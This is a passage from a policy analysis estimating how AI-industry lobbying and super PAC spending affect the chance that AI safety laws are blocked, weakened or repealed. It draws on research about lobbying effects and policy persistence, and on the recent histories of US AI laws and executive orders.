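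The 55% is the model's estimate of the bill's chances in a world without lobbying, which nobody could observe. In a working-paper version summarised by Rode, the reduction was up to 12 points, so the figure of 13 was fairly stable between versions. By the same estimate, the bill had a 45% chance of failing even without lobbying. Meng mentions other reasons for its defeat, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

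The study also shows that the harm from lobbying can far exceed the money spent on it. Earlier research had estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion in climate damage. Thirteen percent of that is about $60 billion, or $86 of expected damage for every dollar spent on lobbying.

### From dollars to percentage points

The simplest conversion is to divide the 13 points by $700 million, which gives 0.019 points per million dollars. If safety advocates prompted opponents to spend $70 million, the middle estimate in the previous section, that spending would lower a rule's chance of survival by 1.3 points. At the same rate, opponents would have to spend almost $1.1 billion to produce the 20-point rise in the example.

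Opponents spent less than half of the $700 million, but this calculation attributes all of it to them. Their lobbying also had to offset whatever the supporters achieved. If opponents spent at most $350 million and lowered the bill's chances by at least 13 points, each million dollars produced a drop of at least 0.037 points, and $70 million would produce a drop of at least 2.6 points.

An average rate is also a poor predictor of what additional money would do. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* reports diminishing returns to lobbying, both for those who stand to gain from a policy and for those who stand to lose. The first $70 million spent against a previously unopposed law would therefore reduce its chance of survival by more than the average suggests, while $70 million added to an existing campaign of several hundred million would reduce it by less.

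The most serious problem is that opponents of Waxman-Markey were blocking a bill, while opponents of an enacted law have to get something passed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) found that this difference matters a great deal. Across 98 issues, 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and failed campaigns.

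*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers avoided studying only famous fights. They selected registered lobbying organisations at random, giving more weight to active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue he or she had worked on most recently. Through more than 300 interviews, they identified 214 competing sides and 2,221 major participants. One proposal, to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills, had nearly 100 groups behind it and no organised opponents, and only two members of the House voted against it. It still failed, because the Senate ran out of time and the president vetoed a spending bill that would have included it.

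Defenders of the status quo have several advantages, which Baumgartner and colleagues identified and Kang (2015) summarises in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*. Legislators have little attention to spare for new proposals. A bill has to get past committees, both chambers and the president, so its opponents need to stop it only once. They can also point to the unknown consequences of any change. These advantages help the companies that oppose an AI law until it passes, and then help the law's defenders, who can stop a repeal bill at any of the same stages.

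Money may still affect outcomes even though resources are only weakly linked to success. Leech and colleagues found that the two sides of an issue usually had fairly similar resources, partly because poorer citizens' groups often had businesses as allies. If each side's money offsets the other's, spending will be a poor predictor of who wins, even though a side that stopped spending might do badly.

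### What energy lobbying achieved

Kang tried to separate the effect of money from everything else that influences a policy's chances of becoming law. The study covers 538 energy policies proposed in Congress in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. Kang analysed provisions rather than whole bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another.

Companies don't disclose how much they spend lobbying on each policy. Kang grouped the main lobbying organisations into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewable energy. Kang assumed that each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar of lobbying would bring it only a dollar of expected benefit, then chose the model's parameters to best fit the policies Congress enacted, the coalitions that lobbied on each one and each coalition's total spending.

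Lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by 0.054 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. Opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of each other's effect, but the effect was small even without this cancellation. A lone opponent who spent $3 million would lower a policy's chances by at most 1.19 points, and the confidence interval for that estimate includes zero. A lone supporter who spent the same amount would raise them by at most 0.05 points.

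Returns also diminish quickly. A lone opponent's first $1,000 has an effect of up to 0.12 points, while spending $66,000 has an effect of only up to 0.40 points.

The table applies the two studies to $70 million of opposition spending. The Kang figures use that study's formula far outside the range of its data, since $70 million is about 240 times what the coal coalition spent on an average policy.

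| Method | Change in the chance of enactment or repeal from $70 million |
|---|---|
| Meng and Rode, dividing by all spending | 1.3 points |
| Meng and Rode, dividing by opponents' spending | at least 2.6 points |
| Kang, blocking a policy that would otherwise pass | 2.9 points |
| Kang, promoting a repeal that would otherwise fail | 0.12 points |

The estimates for blocking are surprisingly close given how different the methods are. The estimate for repeal is about 24 times smaller, but much less reliable. Kang warns that opponents' advantage over supporters may disappear if the model uses a different formula for how spending affects enactment.

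It's also unclear whether AI companies would keep that advantage after a law passed. The companies that lobbied effectively against Waxman-Markey expected to lose money, but they were also defending the status quo. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that the losers might have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but said they lacked the data to test these explanations. AI companies should lobby just as effectively for repeal if companies facing losses organise better, but less effectively if the advantage came from defending the status quo.

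In the invented example, all these estimates make *b*, the share of the rule's value lost to induced opposition, much smaller than assumed. If the chance of reversal rose by 3 points instead of the assumed 20, *b* would be 0.015 instead of 0.10, and backlash against the rule itself would reduce the campaign's value from 4.0 to about 3.9 instead of 3.5. An analyst who wants to keep the 20-point rise needs a reason to think that AI money is far more effective than energy money was, or that the rule is unusually easy to reverse.

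The same research is less reassuring about rules that legislators have not yet adopted, because opponents only have to block them. Of the 493 policies that failed in Kang's sample, Congress enacted only two in the next four years, both in response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Blocking a policy once can therefore remove most of its value. Kang's estimates also leave out policies that potential sponsors never proposed because they expected too much opposition.

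### A contest function

Economists often describe fights of this kind with a contest function, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. The simplest version, based on work by the economist Gordon Tullock, is

chance of survival = S ÷ (S + O),

where S is the effort of the law's supporters and O is the effort of its opponents. If S is 60 and O is 40, the law has a 60% chance of surviving and a 40% chance of reversal, as in the earlier example before any backlash.

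Now suppose a win induces another 20 units of opposition. The chance of survival falls to 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. A further 20 units would lower it to 43%, a drop of 7 points instead of 10, so opposition has diminishing returns. If supporters answer the first 20 units with 20 of their own, the chance is 80 ÷ 140, or 57%, which recovers most of the loss. To raise the chance of reversal from 40% to 60%, opponents would need to increase their effort from 40 units to 90 while supporters stayed at 60.

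Under this function, the cost of changing a rule's chance of survival by one percentage point depends on how much each side is already spending. If supporters had started with 600 units and opponents with 400, the same 20 units would have lowered the chance of survival by only about 1 point. An analyst therefore needs to know each side's existing spending as well as how much opposition spending the win added.

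A law also has some protection that nobody has to pay for, because repeal requires a new decision. One way to represent this is to add a fixed amount, K, to the supporters' effort:

chance of survival = (K + S) ÷ (K + S + O).

If K is 300 and the other figures are unchanged, the chance of reversal starts at 10%, and 20 units of induced opposition raise it to about 14%. For a bill that has not yet passed, K counts on the opponents' side. Kang's energy model has a similar starting point, since policies often fail even when nobody lobbies against them. Only 8% of the policies that supporters alone lobbied for became law.

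Effort is hard to measure because money is only part of it. Banks have tried for decades to stop credit unions from expanding, and Leech and colleagues describe them losing repeatedly despite having more money and lobbyists. The credit unions had a small-town image the public liked and a federal agency concerned with their survival. A popular AI law with allies in government may likewise be much more likely to survive than one would expect from its supporters' budget.

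### Money in elections

Leading the Future has concentrated on elections, where money affects laws less directly. It must first change who wins or how a legislator votes, and that must then change what happens to a law. Suppose $8 million raises a friendly candidate's chance of winning by five percentage points, and having this candidate in Congress raises the chance of preemption by one point. The $8 million then raises the chance of preemption by 0.05 points.

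Most research on whether donations change votes in Congress has found little effect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions from political action committees. About three in four estimates either showed no statistically significant effect or associated more money with less support.

They also analysed House members' votes on bills that mattered to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's score by at most 2 points on a scale of 100, while replacing a member with someone from the other party moved the seat's score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with their own record over time, the effect of money disappeared. Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree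 with them, which makes donations look more persuasive than they are.

This helps to explain why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them, a question Tullock asked in 1972. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. If donations reliably bought policy, companies should have been giving far more. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee. The average gift from an individual was about $115, and Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons that people give to charity.

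Their explanation fits Leading the Future less well, since it depends on a handful of very large donors and uses a kind of committee that did not exist when they wrote. Kang's explanation suits such donors better. The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 lobbying on each one. Shifting a policy's chances by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $800,000, so lobbying can pay very well while hardly changing those chances. Kang puts the average return at 137–152%. By the same reasoning, an investor with billions at stake in AI could sensibly spend millions on a small chance of success, so the size of the spending is weak evidence that it works.

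Whether campaign money changes who wins depends on the kind of election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Most compared voters a campaign had contacted (by mail, telephone, advertising or a visit) with similar voters it had not contacted.

| Type of election | Average effect on support among those contacted | 95% confidence interval |
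|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Primary | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The result for general elections means that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels, which give most voters all the information they want. Contact months before a general election appeared to change minds, but the effect faded before election day. Persuasion should be easier in primaries, where voters have no party labels to guide them, but the estimate comes from a handful of very different studies and its confidence interval includes zero. There was also less evidence on television and online advertising than on mail and personal contact.

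These experiments measured only persuasion. A super PAC could also affect an election by discouraging a candidate from running or by attracting press coverage. But their results suggest that an attack on the sponsor of an AI law should be more dangerous in a primary than in a general election.

### The Bores primary

The primary that Alex Bores lost in June 2026 is the clearest test so far. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and AI safety groups spent up to $19 million for him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts Public First's share of the spending for Bores at roughly $12 million, while Stan puts it at about $15 million. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores was a close second in a field of five.

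A contest function applied only to the AI money would have given Bores a 70% chance of winning, since his side spent $19 million of the $27 million. Adding Michael Bloomberg's $10 million contribution supporting Lasher reduces that to 51%. Both figures leave out the candidates' own fundraising and Lasher's status as the favourite, and one result can't show whether either figure was reasonable. Because the race was close and had no party labels, $8 million of attacks could have decided it, but they could also have won Bores sympathy, as some supporters of regulation told Politico.

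Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the race showed how much money the AI safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress dismissed this as spin. Other evidence in Politico favours Carson's reading. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue the committee should have supported Bores, since Lasher wants a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not.

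The attack does not seem to have made RAISE less likely to survive. The seat was in Congress rather than the state legislature that could repeal the law, and Leading the Future wasn't seeking repeal. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, cited the committee's support for the final version of RAISE as evidence that it does not oppose state laws as such, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

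That support followed the concessions Governor Hochul had negotiated, which may have protected the law. Meng and Rode recommend similar concessions for climate bills. They calculated that giving more free emission permits to companies that opposed Waxman-Markey would have reduced the lobbying against it and made it more likely to pass. Such concessions lower V, the value of the rule, but they can also lower the chance of reversal. In the invented example, cutting V from 100 to 95 would be worthwhile if it raised the share of the rule's value that survives from 0.70 to at least 0.74.

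### Win rates and the November results

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two were waiting for their elections, according to CNBC. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the Bores race.

These records are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, as Kovacevich told Rogelberg, and incumbents usually win. If each of Leading the Future's candidates had a 95% chance of winning without its help, about 24.7 wins would be expected in the 26 finished races, so 25 wins would not be evidence that its money had any effect. A fair test would compare its candidates with similar ones it did not support.

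The super PACs' record looks worse when measured in dollars instead of candidates. In *Election results*, White examined primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs in 88 seats. The spending succeeded in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the $133.8 million went to the losing side. The losing money was therefore concentrated in a few expensive races. Some of it was bound to lose because super PACs spent on both sides of the same race.

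In the general election, the AI networks mostly avoided races they might lose. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Leading the Future lost the competitive race it spent the most on. Stan reported that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Because Republicans lost with funding from both sides of the regulation debate, the parties' fortunes probably mattered more than AI spending.

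This is roughly what we would expect from Kalla and Broockman's experiments, but it doesn't prove that the money had no effect, since Graham might have lost by more without it. The value of any goodwill the network bought in safe seats will depend on how the members holding those seats vote on preemption and new AI bills.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman made the remark before the general election, and he had reason to distance the company from a network that OpenAI's president helps to fund. The election results still support the remark, at least as a judgement on winning competitive elections. If the donors agree, they may give less in 2028. They may also move the money into lobbying against new bills, where Meng and Rode's study suggests it would do more harm.

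## How often enacted laws are repealed after organised opposition

In the invented example, a rule had a 40% chance of reversal before any backlash and 60% after it. Both figures look high compared with the rate for most laws. In the best long-run data, about 0.2% of state policies disappear each year. But most of those policies had no committee with tens of millions of dollars working against them. For laws whose opponents stay organised, the evidence is thinner, and the rates are probably several times higher.

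### Close referendums since 1900

The best evidence on persistence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who tracked more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. Popular policies pass more easily and probably also last longer, so comparing all adopted policies with all rejected ones would be misleading. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, keeping only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the passing line, usually 50%. A measure that won 51% of the vote probably had much the same support as one that won 49%, and luck largely decided which passed. If their later histories differ greatly, passing is the likely reason.

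After 100 years, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing increased the chance that a proposal was in force by over 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums.

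The repeal rate is the share of narrow winners no longer in force after a century, which was about 20%. Persistence is the difference between the shares of winners and losers in force at that point, which was about 40 percentage points. Of the roughly 80 in every 100 narrow winners still in force, about 40 would have been in force even if they had lost the first vote, and about 40 were in force because they had won it. Later adoption of the losers therefore reduced the effect of winning about twice as much as repeal did.

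In the formula, repeal lowers *s*, the surviving share of the rule's value, while later adoption lowers *V*. An analyst who uses the 40-point gap for *s* and also lowers *V* for later adoption counts later adoption twice.

Supporters of a defeated measure often try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local votes on land conservation. Towns that narrowly rejected a first measure later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than towns that narrowly approved one.

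Winning has a more lasting effect if nobody else would have tried again after a defeat. Freitas-Groff estimated that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points, compared with about 40 for winning one particular vote. The 60-point estimate suits a donor whose campaign is the only one likely to happen. For a frontier AI bill that several groups would reintroduce every year, the 40-point estimate is closer, but may still be too high.

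Freitas-Groff concluded that passing a policy keeps it in force for an average of at least 100 years more than it would have been otherwise, while cost-effectiveness estimates such as Hickman's typically assume about five. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a short assumed period can also account for other doubts, such as whether a different policy would have had the same effect. Freitas-Groff thought such substitution was probably uncommon but still suggested that 50 to 100 years might be a reasonable figure.

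### Falling attention

Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to a loss of attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards interest falls back to normal. Repeal requires somebody to care enough to start a new campaign, and for most policies nobody does. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built up their own support over time.

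If this is right, policies that keep attracting attention should be less persistent. Persistence was indeed lower for policies that had more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people, though Freitas-Groff described the difference as real but not dramatic. A policy's importance, judged by its expected effect on the state budget or by a subjective rating, made no difference.

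This makes 0.2% a year too low for a frontier AI law. A lasting committee like Leading the Future can keep legislators interested in an issue after the public has moved on, and AI will also stay in the news. But most voters will never deal with an incident-reporting rule directly, so the law itself could become obscure while AI remains prominent.

Freitas-Groff also looked for signs that policies provoked a reaction and found only slight ones. That test covered later changes to the same policy, so it can't rule out damage to other laws.

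### Federal laws and programs

Congress repeals parts of laws far more often than whole ones. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* describes how Jordan Ragusa, a political scientist, recorded when Congress repealed any provision of landmark federal laws enacted between 1951 and 2006. The risk of such a repeal rose for about ten years after passage and then declined. According to Good Authority, a political science site, it peaked at about 13% in each two-year Congress and was perhaps 3% after 40 years.

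Even the peak rate is a poor guide to how much of a law's value is lost. In 2010 Ragusa used the same model to forecast the future of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law passed that year. He estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision if Republicans won only the House, and a 69% chance that the Congress after that would do so if they had won full control of government. He warned that much of this risk was due to the law's size, which he guessed at 1,300 provisions. In 2011 Congress did repeal one provision, a requirement that businesses file tax forms on suppliers who sold them more than $600 of goods, but the rest of the law stayed in force.

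Repeals of whole laws are rarer. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per Congress. These figures don't show what share of major laws were repealed, because they don't include how many could have been.

Their data are more useful for showing when repeals happen. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 met both conditions. For that Congress, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity would raise the probability of repeal by 208%. Tax laws and wartime laws are also unusually likely to be repealed.

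Ragusa later argued in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is harder than passing a new law, for three reasons. First, a repeal bill leaves little to bargain over, because legislators must choose between the existing law and the situation before it. Second, the party that passed the law will defend it as part of its record. Third, people who benefit from the law will fight to keep it, while the savings from repeal are spread thinly across everyone else.

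That last reason is reversed for AI safety laws. Millions of recipients would notice if a pension ended, but a rule that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely provides no regular payment for people to miss. Its costs fall on a few companies that would gain directly from repeal. AI safety laws should therefore be easier to repeal than social programs, unless advocates stay organised to defend them or companies come to prefer a settled rule.

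Congress can quickly make large cuts even to laws with wealthy beneficiaries. Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidises clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025, partly because companies in Republican districts received its money. In July 2025, Congress ended or shortened many of the Act's clean energy tax credits.

Federal programs, of which a single law may create dozens, are also most at risk early on. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how long such programs last. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik summarised their finding as a 4–5% chance each year that a program will end or "mutate" during its first decade. Over ten years that adds up to a 34–40% chance. The 40% in the invented example is therefore realistic if it includes substantial changes, but probably too high for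 outright repeal.

### Executive orders and regulations

A later president can cancel an executive order without Congress. The political scientist Sharece Thrower did one of the few studies of how long these orders last. *Between Two Fires*, which extends that work, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fall into more than one group.

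The 31% includes many routine revocations. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of which had already served their purpose. The chance of revocation in the next full presidential term is a better guide to political risk. For non-ceremonial orders issued between 1937 and 2020, that chance was about 11%, and it was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

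Controversial orders can face a much greater risk of reversal than an average of this kind indicates. Good Authority found that presidents reversed earlier orders at nearly the same rate whether or not the White House had changed parties, and suggested that this was because most orders are routine. But orders on disputed subjects can change with every administration. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* describes how President Trump restricted federal employees' unions in 2018 and then, in his second term, cancelled the Biden order that had lifted the restrictions.

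Regulations, unlike statutes, are subject to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress and a new president overturn rules issued in roughly the last 60 legislative days of the previous administration. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025’s public laws are Biden rule killers*, Congress had used the Act successfully only once before Trump's first term, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. Of the first 31 laws enacted in the Congress that began in 2025, 16 were reversals under the Act. A safety rule finished in the last months of a presidency therefore faces a risk that it would have avoided a year earlier.

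### Laws whose opponents stayed organised

None of these rates is limited to laws that faced an organised campaign after adoption. One attempt at a full set of such campaigns is small. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, looked for the major drives to repeal domestic measures passed by Congress since 1900. They used counts of *New York Times* articles containing both "Congress" and "repeal", and checked the results against the parties' election platforms. Three drives stood out:

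- Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, became part of the Constitution in 1919. Its opponents won repeal in 1933.
- The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 restricted labour unions. An attempt to repeal the whole act failed in 1949, and unions have never managed to remove the clause they most disliked, which lets states ban compulsory union fees. The Democratic platform called for full or partial repeal nine times between 1948 and 1980.
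- The Affordable Care Act survived a Republican repeal drive that lasted from 2010 to 2017.

One repeal in three cases is a rate of 33%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Long fights also get more newspaper coverage, so a law that opponents get repealed within months may never produce enough articles to appear in the set.

In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which protected older Americans from very large medical bills and charged them for the cover, with richer people paying the most. Many of those people already had similar insurance and objected to paying twice. Congress repealed the law in 1989. An Econlib essay calls this the main successful repeal its author knows of, and notes that it does not fit all of Ragusa's conditions.

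Cook County, which includes Chicago, reversed itself even faster. Its tax of one cent per ounce on sweetened drinks took effect in August 2017. Shops and the drinks industry campaigned against it, while Michael Bloomberg paid for advertisements defending it. In October the county board voted to repeal the tax, and it expired on December 1.

Both measures imposed charges that ordinary people could see themselves paying. Frontier AI laws don't, so a similar revolt is unlikely. But the two cases show that a law can be repealed before its supporters have had time to demonstrate any benefit.

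The repeal of Australia's carbon price fits Ragusa's account of party competition more closely. The price took effect in July 2012, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, made abolishing it a central promise of the 2013 election. He won, and parliament repealed it in July 2014. Industry groups had also campaigned against the price, but they needed a party willing to take up their cause. An AI law identified with one party would face a similar danger whenever the other party wins.

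The Affordable Care Act faced the same kind of partisan opposition but lost much less. After failing to repeal it in 2017, Republicans reduced the penalty for not having insurance to zero. Patashnik (2020) reports in *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* that this increased the share of people without insurance, although the insurance markets did not collapse as some had predicted. A count of whole-law repeals would record no loss, while Ragusa's count of repealed provisions would treat the law as repealed. An estimate of *s* should fall between the two, depending on how much the penalty contributed to the law's value.

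### State renewable energy standards

Famous repeals are a biased sample, because people remember the Cook County tax and forget local taxes that nobody overturned. Following every law of one type, whatever happened to it, avoids this bias. State renewable energy standards, which require utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources, are a good candidate because they regulate companies, many of which stayed organised.

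The political scientist Leah Stokes studied fights over clean energy laws in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. She argues that interest groups often misjudge a law's effects when it is passed, and that utilities and fossil fuel companies organise to weaken it once they see those effects. Kansas adopted its clean energy standard in 2009 and made it voluntary in 2015. Ohio adopted one in 2008 with almost no dissent, froze it for two years in 2014 and cut its target in 2019.

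These states were unusual. About thirty states adopted binding standards, mostly between the late 1990s and the late 2000s, and by the end of 2021 only Kansas, West Virginia and Montana had ended theirs outright. That is roughly 10% over about fifteen years. Counting Ohio and other states that weakened their standards would raise the figure, but several states set much higher targets.

This set is probably the closest match to state AI laws, though not an exact one. Wind and solar power became much cheaper, which made the standards easier to meet and created companies with a reason to defend them. AI safety laws may create a similar group of auditors and safety firms, but it would be much smaller.

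### Converting to a yearly rate

These rates cover periods from one year to a century, so an analyst has to convert them before comparing them. If a share R of laws is lost over n years, and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n).

In the invented example, a 40% risk of repeal over ten years equals a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or 5.0%. Dividing 40% by ten gives 4%, which is too low because fewer laws remain to be repealed each year. At 4% a year, only 34% would be repealed after a decade. If backlash raises the ten-year risk from 40% to 60%, the yearly risk rises from 5.0% to 8.8%.

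| What was followed | What counts as a loss | Reported rate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State policies that narrowly won referendums | No longer in force | About 20% in 100 years | 0.2% |
| State renewable standards | End of the mandate | About 10% in 15 years | 0.7% |
| Executive orders | Revocation in the next full term | 11% in 4 years | 2.9% |
| Federal programs in their first decade | Ending or substantial change | 4–5% a year | 4–5% |
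| Landmark federal laws at peak risk | Repeal of any provision | 13% in 2 years | 6.7% |

The rates differ by a factor of about thirty, and much of that difference comes from how a loss is defined. For a state frontier law with organised opponents, a risk of 1% to 5% a year seems reasonable for repeal or serious weakening by the state itself. That gives a ten-year risk of 10% to 40%, with the invented example at the top of the range.

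Preemption has to be counted separately from repeal. If Congress overrides a state law, the text can remain in the state's statutes without any effect, and a study of repeals would count the law as surviving. Court rulings can have the same result.

### Why the first few years matter most

A yearly rate doesn't show when repeal is most likely, and timing matters a great deal for a rule whose value falls mainly within a decade. Suppose a rule is worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If the whole 40% risk of repeal falls at the end of the first year, repeal would destroy 90, so the expected loss is 36 and *s* is 0.64. If the risk falls at the end of the ninth year, repeal would destroy only 10, so the expected loss is 4 and *s* is 0.96.

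If the risk of reversal is a steady 5% a year, about 80% of the law's value remains on average. This matches the 0.8 in the invented example, which assumed that any reversal came halfway through. A steady risk of 2% would raise *s* to 0.91, and the campaign would be worth about 4.6 instead of 4.0 before accounting for backlash.

The studies disagree about which early years carry the greatest risk of repeal. The landmark laws Ragusa studied were most at risk about ten years after passage, by which time this rule would have produced nearly all its benefit. Legislators ended or froze the standards in Kansas and Ohio after about six years. The Australian carbon price lasted two years, and the Cook County tax lasted four months. An analyst should therefore check when elections fall, since the election of a hostile governor or legislature in the rule's second year does far more damage than one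 in its eighth.

Long persistence also adds little value if a law is useful for only a short time. Freitas-Groff noted that a policy could stop mattering after 50 years even if it remained in force, and gave transformative AI as a possible reason. If a frontier law matters only until much more capable systems make it obsolete, its chance of being in force in 2126 adds nothing to V.

Opponents can do considerable damage in this period without repealing the law. Ohio's freeze, for example, lasted two years. If legislators suspend the ten-year rule for its first two years, it loses 20 of its 100 units of value, the same as the expected loss from a 40% chance of repeal after five years.

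## What has happened to AI rules enacted so far

AI rules are too new to have their own repeal rate. Of the main ones adopted so far, only President Biden's executive order has been repealed outright. Colorado weakened its AI Act before it took effect, and the European Union postponed part of its own. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any of them.

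### Biden's executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

The change of government explains this repeal better than any reaction to AI safety advocacy. In a single document, Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Opposition to AI rules probably made some difference, since the Republican platform had singled out the AI order for repeal and Andreessen and Horowitz gave AI policy as one reason for endorsing Trump. But he would probably have cancelled the order without their support. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute also continued its work testing models, under a new name.

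### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, before it could become law, so it was not a reversal. The bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026 and contains none of those duties. It instead requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

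Opposition from AI companies and investors probably best explains Newsom's veto. His stated objection, which had some merit, was that the bill singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in a weakened form. The legislature's text barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final version has no such ban and much smaller fines. Company lobbying, her complaints about vague drafting and the wish to match California all contributed to the changes. She negotiated them before signing, so they were a condition of the law's adoption rather than a reaction to it. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet.

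Illinois passed its frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. Nobody has repealed any of the three laws, but this is weak evidence that they will last, because they have existed for a combined total of only about two and a half years. If each had a 20% chance of repeal every year, there would still be a 57% chance of no repeals in that time.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, has been weakened more than any of the frontier laws. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than with catastrophic risk, so it is more useful as a comparison than as an example of an AI safety win.

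Colorado legislators first moved the law's start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before any court had decided the case.

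The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 1, 2027. Companies must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision is adverse, companies must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law drops the old law's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments.

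The outcome is best classified as a weakening with an eleven-month delay. Someone counting repeals might instead record a total loss, because the bill formally repeals the 2024 text and reenacts it in a new form. AI Law Tracker, an unofficial website, still lists the 2024 act as enacted, with the replacement's start date, so anyone relying on it would record that the act survived.

If the act were worth the same amount each year for ten years, the delay would reduce its value by about 9%. Losing the duty of care could reduce it much more. The delay may also get longer. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its new rules before the duties under them begin, or to allow a grace period (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

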